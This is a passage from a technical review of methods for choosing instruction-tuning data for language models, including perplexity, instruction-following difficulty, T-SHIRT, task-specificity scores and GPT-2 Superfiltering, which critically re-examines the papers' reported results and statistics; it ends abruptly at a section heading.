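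*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) provides stronger evidence for low perplexity, but for choosing among answers to the same request. Its method, GRAPE, keeps every request, collects answers from different language models, and selects the one to which the target model assigns the highest probability. The reasoning is that tuning uses very little data compared with pretraining, so answers far from what the model would naturally write can distort what it has already learned. Comparing answers to the same request also means that differences in their probability can't be due to some tasks being harder than others.

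Zhang and colleagues describe GRAPE as ranking answers by the probability of the whole text, whereas perplexity is based on the average loss per token. If they ranked answers exactly as described, GRAPE favours short ones. For example, an answer of 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 has a total loss of 100, while an answer of 60 tokens with an average loss of 1.5 has a total loss of 90. The shorter answer is more probable even though its perplexity is higher (4.5 against 2.7).

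In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues had six language models answer about 80,800 requests in mathematics, programming and logic, and removed answers with wrong final results. They then trained four target models on the most probable of the remaining answers. Average scores were 2.7 to 13.8 points higher than after training on the remaining answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the six.

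A second experiment also tested choosing answers at random. It used the public training data of two open projects, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, which often contain different answers to the same request. Each training set had the same 350,400 requests, with one answer to each. The scores below are averages over six measures.

| Target model | Least probable answers | Random answers | Most probable answers |
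|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

The order is the same for all three models, which is good evidence that fit to the target model matters. The original table labels the first column's results "Highest", apparently meaning highest perplexity, since the text describes a baseline of least probable answers and no other row matches it. But the averages overstate how broad the benefit is. Two of the six measures come from AlpacaEval 2.0, and these account for nearly two-thirds of Qwen's gain over random choice. Qwen's scores on BBH and MMLU barely changed.

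Lowering perplexity also stops helping at some point. A model's own answers should fit it better than answers from other sources, so Zhang and colleagues trained base models on solutions written by tuned versions of the same models. Average scores were 4.3 to 7.4 points lower than after training on the original data. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety among the solutions.

### When low perplexity picks the wrong style

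Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, also start from the idea that a model learns best from familiar answers, but they argue that perplexity measures familiarity poorly. A model may easily predict the rest of a text from its opening, yet be very unlikely to write that way itself. On two common-sense tests, deliberately repetitive answers had lower perplexities than GPT-4o's direct ones because repetition is easy to predict.

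Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, compares ways of producing answers, such as asking Claude for a direct answer or asking for step-by-step reasoning. It works on a small sample, typically 50 requests:

1. The target model answers each request in its own way.
2. For each candidate answer, the method adds the target model's answer to a different request to the prompt, as an example of style.
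3. It computes the candidate's perplexity after this longer prompt.
4. It averages the results for each way of producing answers and picks the one with the lowest average.

Because the second step uses the answer to a different request, the target model can't copy the solution. A candidate in a style unlike the model's own then gets a higher perplexity, even if it is fluent and repetitive.

Ren and colleagues give three cases in which plain perplexity would have chosen the worse training data:

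| Target model and task | Type of answer | Accuracy after training | Perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | Step by step | 62.7% | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| | Claude, direct | 59.2% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3, competition mathematics | Step by step | 56.0% | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| | Claude, direct | 49.5% | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5, use of software tools | Step by step | 41.0% | 3.02 | 2.98 |
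| | Claude, direct | 46.1% | 3.14 | 2.90 |

The table contains cases picked as illustrations, so it doesn't show how often perplexity fails. The differences in perplexity are also small, as low as 0.04 for Llama 3, while the differences in accuracy are several points. The new measure requires an extra step and brought a modest gain. Average accuracy over all the tasks was 64.19 percent, which is 1.22 points above the average of the candidate strategies and 0.66 above always using Claude's direct answers.

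### Choosing by task and budget

Some researchers avoid both ends. In a preliminary experiment in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), mathematical solutions with perplexities between 2 and 3 trained the best models. Those between 1 and 2 worked less well, probably because the models had already mastered them, and solutions with very high perplexities were hard to learn. The paper's method mostly samples solutions with perplexities around 2.5 for models with 1.5 billion parameters and around 3.0 for models with 7 billion. *Superfiltering* found that the scale of perplexity varies greatly between scoring models, so these targets don't transfer easily.

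In *PPL-Factory*, Zhang and Gross (2026) change both the score and the part of the ranking they keep. For plain language modelling (predicting ordinary text), they cut the text into blocks of 2,048 tokens and average the loss over each block. Every block has the same length, so length can't affect the ranking.

For mathematical reasoning, they compute separate average losses for the reasoning steps and the final answer, because a combined average would give a short final answer almost no influence. They standardize each loss by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then add the two with weights of 1 for the reasoning and 0.5 for the answer.

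Their choice of examples depends on the budget. With a large budget, they keep the easiest examples, to avoid noisy outliers. With a smaller one, they move to the middle of the ranking, and with the smallest they choose at random within a middle band. They justify this by treating selection as a balance between useful examples and resemblance to the full pool, which leads to:

$$Q^*(s) \propto P(s)\,e^{u(s)/\lambda}$$

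P(s) is the share of the pool with score s, Q*(s) is the ideal share of the selection with that score, and u(s) is how useful such examples are. As λ grows, resembling the pool matters more, and the ideal selection approaches random choice. The formula explains why the best band might shift with the budget, but developers can't use it to choose a band because u(s) is unknown.

Zhang and Gross report that training on 10 percent of the data gives higher accuracy than training on all of it, by 0.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4.8 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. The choice of examples may not explain these gains, because the target models had already been instruction-tuned and might have done better with less further training of any kind. For language modelling, the middle band runs from the 10th to the 80th percentile, so sampling from it amounts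 to choosing at random after removing the easiest tenth and hardest fifth.

### When perplexity can replace a judge

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments select different things. The high-perplexity ablations selected among requests, where a surprising answer may be difficult, odd, short or wrong. GRAPE instead chose between answers to the same request, and the most probable of these is usually a safe choice. For selecting mathematics problems, the middle of the perplexity range seems to work better than either end.

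The favourable experiments also had other safeguards against bad answers. Zhang and colleagues removed wrong answers before their controlled test, and in the larger one they used curated answers, including the preferred ones from existing comparisons. Ren and colleagues gave the correct solutions to the models that wrote the training answers and let them try up to three times. GSM8K and MATH come with worked solutions. Where a developer can check answers in a way like these, the judge's main advantage disappears, and perplexity has the advantage over a fixed grade of reflecting the model to be trained.

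Perplexity may also help in comparing whole datasets. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on data for programming, mathematics and general tasks. Perplexity consistently predicted how well tuning worked, often better than superficial similarity between the training data and the benchmark did. The average over thousands of pairs can be informative even when individual values are too ambiguous to separate good pairs from bad.

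Perplexity is least able to replace a judge on a pool like Alpaca, which has one unchecked answer per request. It can't distinguish a hard, correct answer from a wrong one at any threshold. A developer might still use it to discard the few percent of pairs with the highest perplexity before paying a judge to grade the rest. The ablations make this plausible, but they only show that those pairs are a bad training set by themselves. Removing them from a much larger set might make little difference.

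## Instruction-following difficulty: how much the request helps

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) adjusts a model's loss on an answer for how predictable the answer is without the instruction. Li and colleagues introduced the score in *From Quantity to Quality* and found that instruction-answer pairs with a high IFD made much better training data than pairs with a high loss.

### Two losses for each pair

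Let L(A|Q) be the average loss of answer A after request Q, and L(A) the average loss of the same answer with nothing before it. Li and colleagues define the score as:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{L(A\mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

The answer "The capital is Canberra" had an average loss of 1.15 after a question about Australia. Without the question, a scoring model might give its four tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.002, for an average loss of 3.63. The IFD is 1.15 divided by 3.63, or 0.32, so the question removes about two-thirds of the loss.

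A score near 1 means that the request barely helps. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can't yet get from this request to this answer, and therefore has something to learn from the pair. If the score is above 1, the request makes the answer harder to predict, and they assume that the two don't belong together. The method has five steps:

1. Sort the pool's requests into 100 clusters by their embeddings, and draw 10 pairs from each.
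2. Train the pretrained model on these 1,000 pairs for one epoch, which is a single pass through them.
3. Use the briefly trained model to compute both losses for every pair in the pool.
4. Discard the pairs that score above 1 and keep the highest of the rest, up to the budget.
5. Train the original pretrained model on the pairs kept.

The brief training gives the scoring model a basic ability to follow requests. Without it, the chosen pairs produced the worst models, although training on 10 percent of Alpaca chosen this way still beat training on the whole pool. Training the scoring model on 100 pairs helped little, 300 brought a clear improvement, and more added nothing.

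The choice of pairs for the brief training mattered less. With 10 percent of Alpaca, the winning score against the full-pool model was 1.097 when the 1,000 pairs came from clusters and 1.047 when Li and colleagues drew them at random. The test sets hold about 1,000 requests, so the standard error of each score is nearly 0.03. More training was harmful, though, and a scoring model trained on all of Alpaca chose sets that scored between 0.968 and 1.005. Li and colleagues attribute this to how far that model was from the untrained one. It had also been trained on the answers it was scoring, so its losses may partly have reflected memorization.

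In later experiments with LLaMA2, Li and colleagues skipped the brief training and scored the pool with the pretrained model. In *Superfiltering*, they used GPT-2 for the scoring.

### Results on Alpaca and WizardLM

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the top 5 percent of Alpaca and the top 10 percent of WizardLM. GPT-4 judged both models better than the ones trained on the full pools. Human voters also favored the model trained on the Alpaca subset, with 49 wins and 26 losses in 100 comparisons. Their votes on WizardLM gave the subset model 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, a winning score of 1.06 with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with no difference.

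The benchmark scores need the random baseline to make sense of them:

| Training data | ARC (science) | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, full pool | 42.65 | 76.91 | 41.73 | 39.55 | 50.21 |
| Alpaca, highest 5% by IFD | 53.92 | 79.49 | 36.51 | 38.33 | 52.06 |
| Alpaca, random 5% | 53.52 | 79.33 | 32.90 | 36.67 | 50.61 |
| Alpaca, lowest 5% by IFD | 53.92 | 79.09 | 34.83 | 35.25 | 50.77 |
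| WizardLM, full pool | 53.07 | 77.44 | 37.75 | 42.90 | 52.79 |
| WizardLM, highest 10% by IFD | 52.90 | 78.95 | 33.08 | 41.41 | 51.59 |

The IFD selection from Alpaca gained 11 points on ARC over the full pool, but so did a random selection of the same size. The choice of pairs mattered mainly on MMLU, where the random selection lost 8.8 points and the IFD selection lost 5.2. The IFD selection from WizardLM lost 4.7 points. ChatGPT's grades had the same weakness.

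The newer LLaMA2 models lost less on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 2.8 points when trained on 5 percent of Alpaca and 0.4 points with 10 percent, while the 13-billion-parameter version gained 1.6 points with 5 percent.

Li and colleagues also trained a model on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest IFD scores. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the high-IFD model 87 times and the low-IFD model 5 times. This gap is far larger than the one between the high-IFD and random-choice models (58 to 19), so IFD clearly reflects something about the pairs that affects how people rate the trained model. Yet the low-IFD model's benchmark average was no worse than the random-choice model's. People probably noticed a difference in the writing, which the benchmarks barely measure because the model only chooses among given options.

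### Which tasks score high

Li and colleagues counted the main verb and object of each request at the two ends of the Alpaca ranking. These were the most frequent:

| Highest 5% by IFD | Count | Lowest 5% by IFD | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story | 119 | Rewrite a sentence | 155 |
| Generate a story | 98 | Edit a sentence | 89 |
| Generate a list | 66 | Change a sentence | 37 |
| Explain a concept | 48 | Classify a sentence | 36 |

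"From Quantity to Quality" concludes that IFD finds requests that need creativity and deep understanding. The way IFD is calculated suggests a simpler explanation. When the task is to edit a sentence, the answer repeats most of the request's words, so the request makes nearly every token easy to predict. A request for a story about a journey in space gives the subject but allows thousands of different stories, so it helps much less in predicting the answer. IFD therefore largely measures how open-ended a task is. Open-ended tasks may well be the ones for which tuning is most useful, but a correction that requires knowledge of grammar will still score low.

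This preference hurts performance in mathematics and coding. On the mathematics questions in the WizardLM test set, the model trained on 5 percent of Alpaca won 21 percent of comparisons with the model trained on all of it and lost 42 percent. On code generation, it won 28 percent and lost 39 percent. Each category has only a few questions, but Chen and colleagues had worried about coding after filtering the same pool with ChatGPT.

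### Dividing losses or dividing perplexities

In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues divide the two perplexities instead of the two losses. They describe IFD as comparing "the losses or perplexities", as if the choice made no difference. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so dividing perplexities amounts to subtracting losses:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(A\mid Q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(A)}=\frac{e^{L(A\mid Q)}}{e^{L(A)}}=e^{L(A\mid Q)-L(A)}$$

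The ratio of losses and the ratio of perplexities exceed 1 for exactly the same pairs, so discarding pairs above 1 as mismatched removes the same ones with either ratio. The two ratios can rank the remaining pairs differently. Suppose one answer has a loss of 1.2 with the request and 2.0 without it, and another has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. The loss ratios are 0.60 and 0.50, so the first pair ranks higher, but the perplexity ratios are 0.45 and 0.74, which puts the second pair higher.

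The same thing happens with the five Alpaca examples in Li and colleagues' *From Quantity to Quality*. The paper presents the first two as pairs worth keeping and the other three as pairs to leave out.

| Answer | Loss without the request | Loss with it | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the coronavirus | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Poem about an unseen force | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
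| Summary of a talk about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| "Frustration" | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Opening of *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The printed figure for the poem is 0.928, but the two printed losses give 0.84. The quotation from *Pride and Prejudice* has the lowest ratio of losses, because naming the book removes 95 percent of an already small loss. But its ratio of perplexities is the second highest, above the poem's. A loss can't fall below zero, so the ratio of perplexities can't fall below the exponential of −L(A), which is 0.61 for this quotation. Any answer that the scoring model can easily predict without the request therefore gets a fairly high score, however much the request helps.

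Switching from losses to perplexities therefore changes the filter, making it more likely to select familiar text. Later papers use the same name for both forms, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

### What else produces a high score

Li and colleagues point out that IFD resembles pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two pieces of text are associated. For the perplexity form the relation is exact. With N tokens in the answer:

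$$-\log \mathrm{IFD}=L(A)-L(A\mid Q)=\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{p(A\mid Q)}{p(A)}$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the request and answer. Keeping the highest scores below 1 therefore keeps the pairs with the weakest positive association per token. Weakly associated pairs include a good story and the request for it, an answer to a request so vague that almost anything would do, and an answer that only loosely addresses a clear request.

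A false answer can also get a high difficulty score. If the answer about Australia names Toronto instead of Canberra, and the two names are equally improbable without the question, L(A) stays at 3.63 while L(A|Q) rises to 2.13. The IFD rises from 0.32 to 0.59, so a filter that keeps high scores would be more likely to keep the false answer than the true one.

The length of the answer affects IFD because the log-probability is divided by N, the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a request raises the log-probability of the whole answer by 20. The IFD is then 0.37 if the answer has 20 tokens, but 0.90 if it has 200. Long answers therefore tend to score high. Answers to short requests also tend to score high, because short requests carry less information.

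The evidence is mixed on how often high IFD scores come from vague requests. ChatGPT rated 100 Alpaca requests from each end of the ranking, and those with high IFD scored better for scope, complexity, depth and the knowledge they required, but worse for clarity. But *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that rewriting requests to improve their quality raised the mean IFD from 0.642 to 0.682. If high scores came mainly from unclear requests, the mean should have fallen. Vagueness could still explain many individual high scores, though, and the improved requests may also have been more demanding.

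*Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024) adds a check for loosely related answers. Its reversed IFD measures how much the answer helps the model to predict the request, and here a low score is good. The mutual information is in principle the same in both directions, so the main difference is that the reversed score spreads it over the request's tokens instead of the answer's. For a 200-token answer and a 10-token request, using the perplexity form, a total of 20 gives an ordinary IFD of 0.90 and a reversed IFD of 0.14. If the answer has almost nothing to do with the request and the total is 1, the scores are 0.995 and 0.90. The reversed scores therefore separate a long, relevant answer from an irrelevant one much more clearly than the ordinary scores, which are both high.

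### T-SHIRT: leaving out tokens that the request doesn't affect

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, start from the change that the request makes to each token's log-probability:

$$\Delta_t=\log p(a_t\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})-\log p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The perplexity form of IFD is the exponential of minus the average change in log-probability that the request causes across the answer's tokens. Many of these changes are close to zero. For example, once an answer contains "famous scientist" and "Albert", the next word will be "Einstein" whatever the request was. In Alpaca-GPT4, the request changed the log-probability by at most 0.01 for about 22 percent of answer tokens with GPT-2 as the scoring model, and for about 28 percent with Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B.

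Tokens that the request doesn't affect can make an easy pair look hard. Suppose a request leaves 80 of an answer's 100 tokens unchanged and raises the log-probability of each of the other 20 by 0.5. The average change is 0.1 and the IFD is 0.90. Over the 20 affected tokens alone, the average change is 0.5 and the IFD is 0.61. T-SHIRT uses only the tokens with the largest changes, either the top 50 percent or the top 75 percent across the whole pool.

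Fu and colleagues also found that IFD can depend on trivial wording. When they replaced "average" with "mean" in a request for the average of four integers, its score dropped sharply. T-SHIRT therefore scores 30 copies of each pair, each with small random changes to the token embeddings. It first selects the pairs with the highest average scores, taking twice as many as the budget allows, and then keeps the half whose scores vary least.

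The paper compares several filters by training two models on 5 percent of Alpaca-GPT4. The table gives average scores over all eight benchmarks and over the seven that remain without GSM8K.

| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B, all eight | Without GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, all eight | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 42.2 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 49.0 |
| Random | 43.0 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Longest answers | 46.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 52.9 |
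| DS², with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 45.5 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| IFD, computed by GPT-2 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| T-SHIRT, top 75% of tokens | 47.7 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 53.3 |

GSM8K accounts for two-thirds of IFD's lead over random choice with Llama and for nearly all of it with Qwen. Qwen solved 33 percent of these school mathematics problems after training on random pairs, 77 percent after training on the full pool, and 87 percent after training on the IFD selection. The 2,600 random pairs are unlikely to have removed more than half of the model's arithmetic ability. They may instead have changed how it presents a final answer, which could lower its score because the benchmark requires an exact match.

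The comparison with DS², the judge-based method, also depends on GSM8K. IFD beat DS² by about a point across all eight benchmarks, but without GSM8K, DS² was slightly ahead for Llama and IFD was slightly ahead for Qwen. Choosing the longest answers, which requires no scoring model, did about as well as IFD.

T-SHIRT improves on IFD in every column, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Over six of the benchmarks, dropping tokens alone raised Llama's average from 60.0 to 60.7, choosing stable pairs alone raised it to 60.8, and doing both raised it to 60.9. The two fixes together therefore helped little more than either did alone. The full method took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 12 for IFD.

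### The Task-Specificity Score: comparing with other requests

IFD compares a request with no request at all. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, argue that this misses a kind of weak training example, in which the answer would suit several different requests. A sentence about a passage might answer a question about it and also serve as a summary. Their score separates the instruction I from the input X, such as the passage, and compares the real instruction with K others that someone might plausibly give for the same input:

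$$\mathrm{TSS}=\log\frac{p(A\mid I,X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(A\mid I_k,X)}$$

A language model writes the alternative instructions from the input, without access to the answer. The experiments use four alternatives for each example. If the answer has a probability of 0.2 under the real instruction and an average probability of 0.01 under the alternatives, the score is the natural log of 20, or about 3.0.

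Kadasi and colleagues keep the examples with the highest task specificity, where the instruction matters most. IFD filters do almost the opposite. For example, one instruction asks for "I bought a book" to be put into the passive voice. The answer repeats most of the input, so its IFD is low, and Li and colleagues list this pair among the bottom 5 percent. But its task specificity should be high, because few other instructions about that sentence would produce "A book was bought by me".

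An extended version, TSS++, compares the real instruction only with the alternative instructions that fit the answer best. It also adds a term for the answer's average log-probability, so answers with low perplexity score higher.

The experiments covered three models of about a billion parameters or fewer and three data pools, including Alpaca and Dolly. When 5 percent of the data was selected, some version of the score gave the best result in eight of the nine combinations of model and pool, and random choice did best in the ninth. The best method beat random choice by an average of 0.70 points on the sum of four benchmarks, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. Kadasi and colleagues picked the best method in each case after seeing the results, which favours the score because they tested four versions of it.

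Five of the eight wins also went to versions that weight examples instead of removing them. The paper describes these as training on the whole pool, so they may have used far more data than the random baseline. At 15 percent, the new scores won five times, random choice twice, and perplexity and IFD once each. The gap in IFD is real, but the results so far give little reason to write and score four extra instructions per example.

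### Testing a pair as an example for others

Han and Huang use IFD to measure how useful a pair is instead of how hard it is. They put the pair into the prompt as a worked example and check whether it makes related requests easier to follow. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training.

For each candidate, the method finds the 32 pairs with the most similar requests, sorts them into five clusters, and takes from each cluster the pair whose request a small model rates most complex. It computes the IFD of these five test pairs with and without the candidate in the prompt. The candidate's influence is the average reduction in IFD, with more weight for test pairs less similar to the candidate. The method then selects candidates in descending order of influence, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen.

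GPT-4.1-mini compared models trained on 10 percent of each pool with models trained on all of it:

| Pool and target model | IFD | Influence with the similarity rule | Influence without the similarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.198 | 1.215 | 1.155 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral-7B | 1.248 | 1.261 | 1.198 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.186 | 1.169 | 1.154 |
| WizardLM, Mistral-7B | 1.294 | 1.308 | 1.239 |

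The full method's advantage over IFD is never more than 0.017, which is within the standard error for about 1,000 requests. Without the rule against similar pairs, influence does worse than IFD in all four cases. Much of the full method's performance therefore seems to come from the rule. Adding the rule to plain IFD would be an obvious alternative that needs less computation, since IFD takes two passes of the scoring model per pair and the full method takes 16.

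The two scores select different pairs. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenths of the two rankings share 10.1 percent of their pairs, almost exactly what chance would produce. The correlation between the full rankings is 0.39 on Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 on WizardLM. (The abstract calls the relation negative, but both figures are positive.) Two nearly unrelated selections can therefore produce about equally good models, so neither is likely to be a unique set of best pairs.

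Han and Huang compare their method with random selection only on medical questions, using 30 percent of the pool. Their method did better in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 20 points.

Han and Huang also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Training on the full pool beat every selection method for both models and both pools. With Llama and Alpaca-GPT4, for example, the full pool scored 48.8, against 42.3 for IFD and 42.4 for influence. They conclude that this ability depends more on the amount of data than on its quality. IFD may also score lower because it removes many of the editing and classification tasks, which have strict requirements.

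### A test on code for chip design

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, tested IFD on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Code is a useful test because a simulator can check whether an answer works. Their pool contains 27,532 pairs of a design request and its code. The scores below are the percentages of problems a model solved on its first attempt, averaged over three benchmarks. Each selection other than the full pool contains 20 to 25 percent of the pairs.

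| Selection | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | CodeLlama 7B | SeedCoder 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 37.2 | 32.3 | 37.7 |
| Random | 40.8 | 33.5 | 45.5 |
| Random, from pairs that passed a simulation | 41.6 | 34.6 | 46.3 |
| Highest IFD | 43.5 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| Largest errors early in training (EL2N) | 44.1 | 32.3 | 47.8 |
| Combined method | 44.1 | 38.7 | 48.9 |

The original form of IFD, which uses losses, beat random choice for two models and did worse for the third. Each win amounted to seven more solved problems out of the benchmarks' 262. Removing code that failed a simulation helped all three models, but only by about a point.

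The combined method runs the simulations, sorts the remaining pairs into 100 clusters by their text and circuit structure, and takes the pairs with the highest IFD scores in each cluster. It had the best average for two models and tied with EL2N for Qwen. Shen and colleagues didn't test picking pairs at random within the clusters instead of by IFD, so IFD's share of the gain is unknown. Their significance test against IFD alone doesn't resolve this, because its counts of solved problems don't match their results table.

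Clustering the designs addresses a weakness of IFD. Selecting by IFD alone left 22 of the pool's 100 clusters with no examples in the training data.

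## A small model filters against ChatGPT: results and cost

To compute instruction-following difficulty (IFD) with the target model, a developer has to run that model over the whole pool twice. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues instead scored every pair with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, without training it further. They used the pairs with the highest scores below 1 to train LLaMA2 models 56 and 105 times the size of GPT-2. They also compared this selection directly with one based on ChatGPT's grades.

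### How far the two models agree

GPT-2 can replace LLaMA2-7B as a filter if the two models rank the pairs in much the same order. Their scores don't have to match, although their IFD scores do fall in a similar range, unlike their perplexities.

Li and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each model's scores with ranks from 1 to n, and then uses the difference d between the two ranks of each pair:

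$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose one model ranks five pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four pairs differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. But a developer who kept only the top pair would still get a different one from each model.

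The same thing happens on a larger scale in the real pools:

| Pool | Scoring model | Rank correlation with LLaMA2-7B's IFD | Shared pairs, top 5% | Shared pairs, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.679 | 28% | 49% |
| | GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.693 | 27% | 49% |
| | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 0.802 | 38% | 59% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-2 | 0.788 | 24% | 51% |
| | GPT-2-XL | 0.818 | 18% | 45% |
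| | GPT-Neo | 0.876 | 33% | 62% |
| WizardLM | GPT-2 | 0.802 | 42% | 61% |
| | GPT-2-XL | 0.855 | 44% | 65% |
| | GPT-Neo | 0.893 | 52% | 69% |

On Alpaca, the scores from GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B have a correlation of 0.679, but the models' top 5 percent selections share only about 730 of 2,600 pairs, or 28 percent. Two random selections of that size would share 5 percent. If the scores had a joint normal distribution with this correlation, the overlap would be nearly 40 percent, so the two rankings match less closely at the top than they do overall. The cutoff at 1 may be one reason. A pair that scores 0.99 with one model ranks near the top, but the filter discards it if it scores 1.01 with the other.

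A larger model's scores don't necessarily agree better with LLaMA2-7B's. GPT-2-XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its top pairs on Alpaca-GPT4 overlap less with LLaMA2-7B's. GPT-Neo is slightly smaller than GPT-2-XL, but its scores agree more closely with LLaMA2-7B's on all three pools, perhaps because it was trained on different text. Li and colleagues suggest that scores from models of all sizes agree as much as they do because the models are trained on similar text.

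The low overlap may not matter much if both models select the same kinds of task. In Alpaca, writing a story is the most common request in both top groups, with 119 examples for LLaMA2-7B and 117 for GPT-2. Rewriting a sentence is the most common in both bottom groups. But the selections are not interchangeable, since LLaMA2-7B's top group contains 104 requests to generate a list, compared with 47 in GPT-2's.

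### Training on GPT-2's selection

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on parts of Alpaca chosen with different scoring models. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with one trained on the full pool:

| Share of Alpaca kept | GPT-2 | GPT-2-large (774 million) | GPT-2-XL | GPT-Neo | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.133 | 1.165 | 1.064 | 1.096 | 1.303 |
| 10% | 1.101 | 1.046 | 1.165 | 1.197 | 1.330 |
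| 15% | 1.193 | 1.193 | 1.128 | 1.156 | 1.294 |

All these winning scores are above the random baselines, which stayed just below 1. The four small scoring models did about equally well. GPT-Neo's closer agreement with LLaMA2-7B brought no clear benefit. Its average over the three budgets was 1.150, compared with 1.142 for GPT-2. Scoring with the target model raised the average to 1.309. A developer who wants to limit compute therefore has little reason to choose a scoring model larger than GPT-2, unless they have enough compute to score with the target model.

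People also preferred the model trained on GPT-2's top 5 percent of Alpaca to the model trained on the full pool, by 50 wins to 32 losses with 18 ties. The winning score is 1.18, with a standard error of about 0.09. The lead may not be the same on every pool, since the earlier vote on Alpaca-GPT4 was almost even.

Across ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, models trained on GPT-2's selections from Alpaca scored higher on average than models trained on the full pool, by 0.4 to 1.7 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.1 to 2.3 points at 13 billion. These gains are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues give no random baseline for the benchmarks, and in their earlier experiments a model trained on a random 5 percent of Alpaca also did much better on ARC than one trained on the full pool.

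They also tried adding diversity. They kept the top 20 percent of the pool by GPT-2's scores, then used a facility location function to cut this to 2 percent of the pool, or 1,040 pairs. The function favours a subset that contains a close match for every candidate, so it avoids choosing many similar pairs while leaving other groups out. The resulting models scored 1.028 on Alpaca and 1.078 on Alpaca-GPT4 against models trained on the full pool. This is good for so few pairs, but the test didn't include 1,040 pairs chosen by IFD alone or at random. Choosing for diversity alone, with a clustering method, did no better than random choice at 5, 10 or 15 percent.

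### The direct contest

In the main comparison, GPT-4 judged the model trained on GPT-2's selection against models trained on three other selections from Alpaca. A score above 1 means GPT-2's selection did better. The last column gives the time each filter took to process the whole pool.

| Filter | GPT-2's winning score, 5% | 10% | 15% | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's IFD | – | – | – | 8 minutes |
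| ChatGPT's grades | 1.028 | 1.174 | 1.170 | 120 minutes |
| Reward model | 1.280 | 1.096 | 1.147 | 1,400 minutes |
| LLaMA2-7B's IFD | 0.853 | 0.761 | 0.927 | 161 minutes |

The test had 218 prompts. Each prompt adds 1 to the total for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so the variance of one result can't exceed 1. The standard error of the winning score is therefore at most:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{218}}\approx 0.068$$

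Against ChatGPT, the 5 percent result is six more wins than losses, which is less than half a standard error, so it is a tie. The leads at 10 and 15 percent are 38 and 37 prompts, or about two and a half standard errors each. The choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain these leads, but they aren't independent confirmations, because both use the same prompts and each filter's larger selection contains most or all of its smaller one. The standard error also doesn't cover variation between training runs, which could shift a score.

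GPT-2's selection also beat the reward model's at every budget, though its lead at 10 percent is only 1.4 standard errors. It lost to LLaMA2-7B's selection by 32, 52 and 16 prompts, and only the 16-prompt loss is compatible with a tie. All three losses are consistent with the comparisons against the full-pool model. At 10 percent, for example, GPT-2's selection scored 0.229 lower than LLaMA2-7B's when each was compared with the full-pool model, and lost by 0.239 when the two were compared directly.

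### Why ChatGPT's selection may have lost

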